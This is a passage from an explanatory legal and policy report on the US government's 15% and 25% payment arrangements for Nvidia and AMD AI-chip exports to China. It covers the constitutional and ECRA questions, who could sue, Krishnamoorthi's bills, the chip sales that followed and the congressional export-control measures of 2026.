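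Eric Talley, a law professor at Columbia, said the deal had "the smell of a governmental shakedown", but he also offered an argument in the government's favour. Governments may ban exports for security reasons, and he compared a ban to a tax of "infinity percent", which makes a 15% levy the milder measure. This is right economically, since Nvidia would much rather keep $85 million of a $100 million sale than lose the sale. But the Constitution lets Congress regulate foreign trade, which can include stopping it, and forbids Congress to tax exports. If a levy were acceptable whenever a ban would be, the government could tax any export by first banning it and then selling permission, and the Export Clause would protect very little.

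It was also unclear what the companies had agreed to. Jeremy Iloulian, a trade lawyer, told Reuters that it was hard to tell whether the payment was an export tax without knowing more about the agreement. In late August Nvidia suggested that it might be able to export H20s without paying if the government never put the requirement into law, according to Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Raises Concerns Over 15% China Sales Fee Lawsuit*. If Nvidia was right, the 15% was closer to a request than a tax. But a company that will need more licences has good reason to pay even if no regulation requires it.

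Calling the deal "clearly unlawful" is slightly too confident. The Taiwan problem leaves the Export Clause argument uncertain for the H20, and a truly optional payment might not have violated the Export Clause or ECRA. But a binding 15% charge like the one Trump described would have been very hard to defend under ECRA.

### Who could take the government to court

Challenging the payment in federal court requires standing, the legal right to sue, which means showing a concrete injury that the government caused and that a ruling could remedy. Nvidia and AMD would have the simplest claim once they had paid, but they had little reason to bring it. As the Congressional Research Service points out, if a court struck down the payment, the government could respond by refusing the licences. On a $100 million sale, Nvidia would risk $85 million in revenue to recover $15 million.

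The exporters who challenged the harbor charge did not face this risk, because the government could not close the ports to a shoe company for suing it. By 1998, about 4,000 similar cases were waiting in the Court of International Trade. But BIS can withhold an export licence for an AI chip at its discretion, which makes an illegal condition on the licence much harder to challenge.

Dong thinks many others could sue. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers face more competition if Nvidia can sell in China. American cloud companies could lose Chinese customers who rent computing power abroad because they can't buy enough chips at home. American AI companies would face stronger Chinese rivals, and other buyers of Nvidia's chips might wait longer or pay more. She argues that all of them can trace their injury to the payment, because Trump's remarks suggest he would not have approved the licences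 without it.

That argument is weaker for the H20 than she suggests. The administration had announced in July that sales would resume, before anyone publicly mentioned a payment. The government could argue in court that it would have issued the licences anyway. If so, cancelling the payment would not help a competitor whose real objection is to the sales.

States have a claim that avoids this difficulty, because the payment could reduce their tax revenue. Most states tax a share of a company's net income based on how much of its sales take place in the state. If Nvidia could not pass a $15 million payment on to its customers, its income would fall by $15 million. A state with an 8% tax rate and a tenth of Nvidia's sales would lose $120,000, assuming it let Nvidia deduct the payment. Dong cites a Supreme Court ruling that a state can sue over the loss of specific tax revenue, though whether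 a particular state qualifies depends on its tax law.

A plaintiff with standing would face another obstacle, because ECRA exempts BIS from the usual court review of agency decisions. Dong argues that judges can still intervene when an agency violates a clear and specific prohibition, and that the fee ban is one. The plaintiffs in the two earlier cases challenging BIS's authority could not identify such a prohibition.

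Only one lawsuit followed. In January 2026, two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware for records of its agreements to pay the government a share of chip sales (Montgomery, 2026, *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China*). They argued that ECRA forbids such payments but did not ask the court to cancel them.

### The BIS License Fee Prohibition Act

Krishnamoorthi described his second bill as "a new pathway to enforcing the law". It was reasonable to look for one, since the companies best placed to sue had so little reason to. Kamlager-Dove, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs subcommittee that oversees BIS, introduced the *BIS License Fee Prohibition Act* (2025), H.R. 5955, in the House on 7 November, with Krishnamoorthi as a cosponsor. According to their press release, the government was reportedly drafting a regulation to put the 15% arrangement into effect.

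The short bill opens with findings that quote the Export Clause and ECRA's fee ban, and adds that controls on exports to China should be based on assessments of national security and economic competitiveness. It then sets out four provisions.

The ban covers "revenue-sharing, fees, or any other monetary arrangement" that a person must accept to receive or keep the benefit of an export licence. It applies whether the government collects the money when a company applies or after it sells the chips, so it would close the loophole in the narrow reading of ECRA. The wording would probably not cover a company handing over shares instead of money. That was a realistic possibility in 2025, when the administration was reportedly discussing a stake in the chipmaker Intel.

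The bill would also bar the government from using money from such arrangements for anything except returning it, whether it collected the money before or after the bill became law. This provision could work without a lawsuit by the companies, and it addresses Krishnamoorthi's worry that revenue would tempt officials to approve dangerous sales.

The refund provision would give the commerce secretary 30 days from enactment to repay licence holders in full. If Nvidia had paid $15 million on $100 million of sales, it would get all $15 million back, even if it had passed part of the cost on to its Chinese customers by raising prices. The bill does not identify a source of money for refunds if the government has already spent what it collected.

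The drafting also leaves a gap because the 30-day refund applies only to money collected up to the day the bill becomes law. If Nvidia later sold another $100 million of chips and the government took $15 million despite the ban, the freeze would stop officials from spending the money, but the bill sets no deadline for returning it. The bill also creates no penalty or new right to sue, so a company that did not get its refund would again have to decide whether to challenge the agency that controls its licences.

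The bill's last provision says that nothing in it authorises an export fee on semiconductors or indicates that such a fee complies with the Constitution or ECRA. This guards against the argument that the fee must have been legal before Congress banned it. The tobacco stamps show why such wording matters. Congress called the stamp an "export tax" when it repealed the charge, and a manufacturer sued unsuccessfully for a refund.

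H.R. 5955 would return Nvidia's payments but leave its licences in place, so the chip sales could continue. On $100 million of sales, Nvidia would keep the full $100 million. Anyone who thinks the H20 is dangerous would see no improvement, and Nvidia would have more to gain from selling. The bill could reduce sales only if the administration refused to issue licences that no longer brought in money. Krishnamoorthi needed H.R. 5022, his August bill requiring approval from Congress, to address the exports themselves.

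## What became of the payments, the bills and the chip sales

Few H20s reached China under the 15% arrangement. In August 2025 Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of them in a single quarter. In February 2026, Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report, put revenue under the August licences at about $60 million. At $12,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 H20s, compared with the 1.3 million that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered.

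### Sales of the H20 and the MI308

About $50 million of the H20 revenue came in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call. The large orders Nvidia had hoped for never arrived, and the company blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. Beijing had urged Chinese companies in August to avoid the H20. On 15 September, its antitrust regulators issued a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them the degraded chips that American rules required. According to Nvidia's May 2026 quarterly filing, the regulators said this broke the terms on which China had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company.

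AMD reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025, more than six times Nvidia's total for the H20. It expected about $100 million more in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *AMD forecasts sequential revenue decline shares fall*.

These sales are weak evidence of new Chinese demand, however. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the orders dated from earlier in 2025 and had been waiting for a licence, as Sun (2026) reports. She thought it prudent not to forecast revenue beyond the $100 million. The sales let AMD recover some of its losses from the April halt. It had warned of charges of up to about $800 million, but after releasing $360 million of reserves it finished the year with about $440 million in charges.

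### Whether either company paid

By May 2026, the government had not published a rule to put the 15% arrangement into effect, although it was reportedly drafting one in November 2025. Nvidia was still telling investors that officials had expressed "an expectation" of receiving "15% or more" of its revenue.

It is unclear whether either company paid. At the 15% rate, Nvidia would have owed about $9 million. AMD would have owed $58.5 million on its sales in late 2025, and another $15 million if its forecast for early 2026 was right. The total would have been about $82 million, but one Wall Street firm had expected the arrangement to bring the government about $2 billion. Nvidia had suggested in August that it might not have to pay without a published rule, and nothing in its later filing indicates that it had since become obliged to pay.

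The Delaware shareholders' suit for Nvidia's records could settle the question for Nvidia but not for AMD. The Congressional Research Service described the suit in March and mentioned no ruling.

Officials issued the first licences when Nvidia was expecting billions in revenue. Money may therefore have influenced their decision, even though the total of $82 million is too little to tempt a government into approving a dangerous sale.

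### The 25% arrangement

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in return for a 25% payment. He said "the same approach" would apply to AMD, Intel and other companies. AMD had applied for a licence for its comparable chip, the MI325, by early February.

The H200 is much more powerful than the H20. It matches the H100's computing speed, giving it a total processing performance of about 15,800, more than six times the 2023 threshold that the H20 stays just below. Krishnamoorthi's August warning about gambling with security to raise revenue therefore applies more strongly to the H200, although this does not prove that revenue was the motive.

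The administration also changed how it would collect the money. On 14 January 2026, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of goods if the commerce secretary finds that they threaten national security. The next day, BIS published a rule that it would consider applications for licences to send H200s to China case by case, rather than presume that it would refuse them. The rule requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips to confirm that they stay within the technical limits.

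The two measures work together because Taiwan makes the chips. A $100 million shipment of H200s now has to travel from Taiwan to the United States, where Nvidia owes $25 million if customs officials value the chips at their sale price. After the laboratory tests them, Nvidia can send them on to China. A shipment of H20s of the same value could have gone straight from Taiwan to China, and Nvidia would have paid $15 million that no published rule required.

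### How far the new form answers the legal objections

The new form has clear advantages for the government because its terms are public and it relies on a law that allows tariffs. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that emergency economic powers do not authorise tariffs, and contrasted them with Section 232, which does. The Court had also read Section 232 in 1976 as allowing licence fees on imports. The president therefore has a far better answer to the objection that only Congress can levy taxes than he had for the 15% arrangement. The money also comes from an import, and BIS's licensing rule does not mention it.

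The Congressional Research Service still doubted that Section 232 covers the tariff. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, startups, public bodies and several other domestic uses. The tariff may therefore apply only to chips bound for China, which enter the country only because BIS requires the testing. The service suggested that a critic could describe the policy as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", the reverse of what the law permits. The commerce secretary had also found that America depends too heavily on foreign chip factories, and taxing chips bound for China does little to reduce that dependence.

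Courts have tended to defer to presidents on Section 232, although a 2024 Supreme Court ruling may make them less willing. Nvidia could also avoid the tariff by making the chips in the United States, which gives it some reason to move production there. But a company that sells few chips to China has little reason to build a factory for them, and the exemptions remove the incentive for most of the chips it sells at home.

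ECRA's fee ban is a more serious problem. The administration issued the tariff and the licensing rule a day apart, for the same chips, to carry out a deal that Trump had announced as a payment for permission to sell. If "in connection with" a licence application covers charges under other laws, collecting the money at customs does not avoid the ban. The government's best answer is that the tariff and the licences do not cover exactly the same chips. The tariff could fall on some chips that stay in the United States, and it would miss any that Nvidia makes there and exports.

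The new form helps the government under the Export Clause because the tariff is formally a tax on imports, which the clause allows. But it also creates a problem, because the clause covers goods exported "from any State". H20s shipped directly from Taiwan may have fallen outside it, while H200s that leave an American laboratory for China are plainly exports from a state. If a court decided that the H200s had entered the country only to leave it again, it could treat the tariff as a tax on goods in the course of export. The government would struggle to defend the tariff as a user fee, because the amount depends on the value of the chips.

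The 25% arrangement is therefore easier to defend than the 15% arrangement, mainly because it rests on a statute and a published rule. It could still be challenged under ECRA, but the companies that pay have the same reason as before not to sue. The Congressional Research Service notes that if nobody with standing sues, Congress's response may decide in practice whether the president can make such deals.

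### H200 sales in 2026

The US government began granting licences for small amounts of H200s in February 2026. By May, Nvidia had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would allow any of the chips in. By its August filing, Nvidia had made some sales, but Beijing had restricted purchases, and the company had shipped only a fraction of what its licences allowed. It took a $0.4 billion charge for surplus H200s and purchase commitments.

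Those H200 shipments made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89.0 billion data centre revenue for the quarter to 26 July. They were therefore worth less than $890 million, and a 25% tariff on them would have come to at most about $220 million. That could still be several times what the government might have collected from the H20 and MI308 together.

Nvidia could not pass any of the tariff on to its Chinese customers, so the charge did not discourage them from buying. It also gives Nvidia little reason to hold back. Nvidia's gross margin that quarter was 75%, so if the H200 earned a typical margin, the company would still make $50 million in gross profit on a $100 million sale, down from $75 million without the tariff.

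Beijing did more than the tariff to keep the H200 out of China. In its May filing, Nvidia complained that its absence from the Chinese data centre market was helping competitors attract developers. It had long made this argument against American controls, but by 2026 Washington was allowing more H200 sales than Beijing would accept. Beijing's resistance also worked against Lutnick's hope of making Chinese developers dependent on American chips.

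Sales did not recover in the autumn. Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the quarter to January 2027 includes no revenue from data centre computing chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that by December the company had stopped selling licensed H200s, though it had earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter.

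### The bills in Congress

Neither of the two bills that Krishnamoorthi backed in response to the 15% arrangement became law. H.R. 5955, which would ban the fees, was still in committee in mid-2026, and H.R. 5022, which would require approval from Congress, had attracted no Republican cosponsors. The wording of H.R. 5955 might also cover the 25% arrangement, because it applies to any "monetary arrangement" that a company must accept to benefit from an export licence. The government would reply that the licence requires only a test and that the tariff comes from a separate law.

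Krishnamoorthi had more success with the GAIN AI Act, which dealt with a different problem. He and Moolenaar led the House version, and Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, championed it in the Senate. The bill would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. This directly addressed the security specialists' complaint that H20s took up factory capacity. But the bill would have limited exports only while American buyers wanted the chips, and it would not have stopped the government from charging for the remaining exports.

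In October 2025, the Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Congress removed it from the final package after Nvidia lobbied against it with support from the White House. Banks later said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the GAIN AI Act.

Another bill, H.R. 6875, applied the same principle as H.R. 5022 and would also come close to a ban. The Congressional Research Service described it in March 2026 as barring licences to export certain chips to China and other countries of concern unless Congress approved each one through a joint resolution.

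In January 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose California district includes Nvidia's headquarters in Santa Clara, replaced Krishnamoorthi as ranking member of the select committee on China. Krishnamoorthi remained on the committee but no longer spoke for its Democrats, a role that had been his main platform.

### The renewed push in late 2026

Chip exports became a top issue again in November 2026, when a spying scandal led Jensen Huang to step down as Nvidia's chief executive. On 12 November the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said consensus was growing in Congress to limit chip exports to China, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). His support mattered because the speaker has great influence over what the House votes on.

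Three days later, Bloomberg Television published an interview in which Krishnamoorthi urged Congress to tighten chip controls before the end of the year. EconoTimes' *US lawmaker seeks tighter chip export controls over Nvidia concerns* (2026) reports that he said a bill he had steered through the House was waiting in the Senate. He also wanted Trump to discuss chips in his coming talks in China, but argued that American enforcement should not wait for Chinese cooperation.

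Krishnamoorthi did not name the bill. He may have meant the Chip Security Act, which he helped introduce in the House in 2025 and which aims to stop smuggling by tracking chips after export. He probably did not mean H.R. 5955, since it was still in committee a few months earlier.

The Commerce Department acted before Congress did, releasing an interim final rule on 16 November. Such a rule can take effect before the public comments on it. Dille (2026) called it the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*.

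The rule covers remote access, in which a Chinese company rents time on an advanced chip in a data centre abroad instead of importing one. Since 19 November, exporters have needed licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule also restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. H.R. 5022 had not clearly covered Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries.

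The defence bill, which has become law every year for more than half a century, was again the best chance of passing new controls in Congress. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers had moved in July to add three export control measures to the bill, and that Beijing had denounced them as a threat to global supply chains. By mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

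On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal, drawing on Bloomberg, describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill and expected to release the text within days.

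Of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act matters most for chip sales. It would ban exports of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips. The MATCH Act would press the Netherlands and Japan to align their controls on chipmaking machines with America's.

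The ban on Blackwell chips would, at least temporarily, stop the sales that H.R. 5022 was meant to prevent. For chips such as the H200, the AI Overwatch Act is much weaker than Krishnamoorthi's bill, because a sale could go ahead if Congress did nothing, whereas H.R. 5022 would still block it. If blocking a licence takes a joint resolution, as blocking an arms sale does, the president could also veto the resolution, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

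None of the three measures, as Faisal describes them, would ban payments for export licences or refund money already collected, which leaves the legality of the payments to the courts or to separate legislation. Senators could at least question the administration about the payments. Lutnick was due to face questions about Nvidia's sales to China, according to Scripps News' *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026), and senators had voted to subpoena him if he skipped a hearing on 17 December, a power Krishnamoorthi had never had as ranking member.

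H.R. 5022 and H.R. 5955 will lapse if they do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Krishnamoorthi will not be able to reintroduce either in the House because he ran for the Senate in 2026 instead of seeking another House term.
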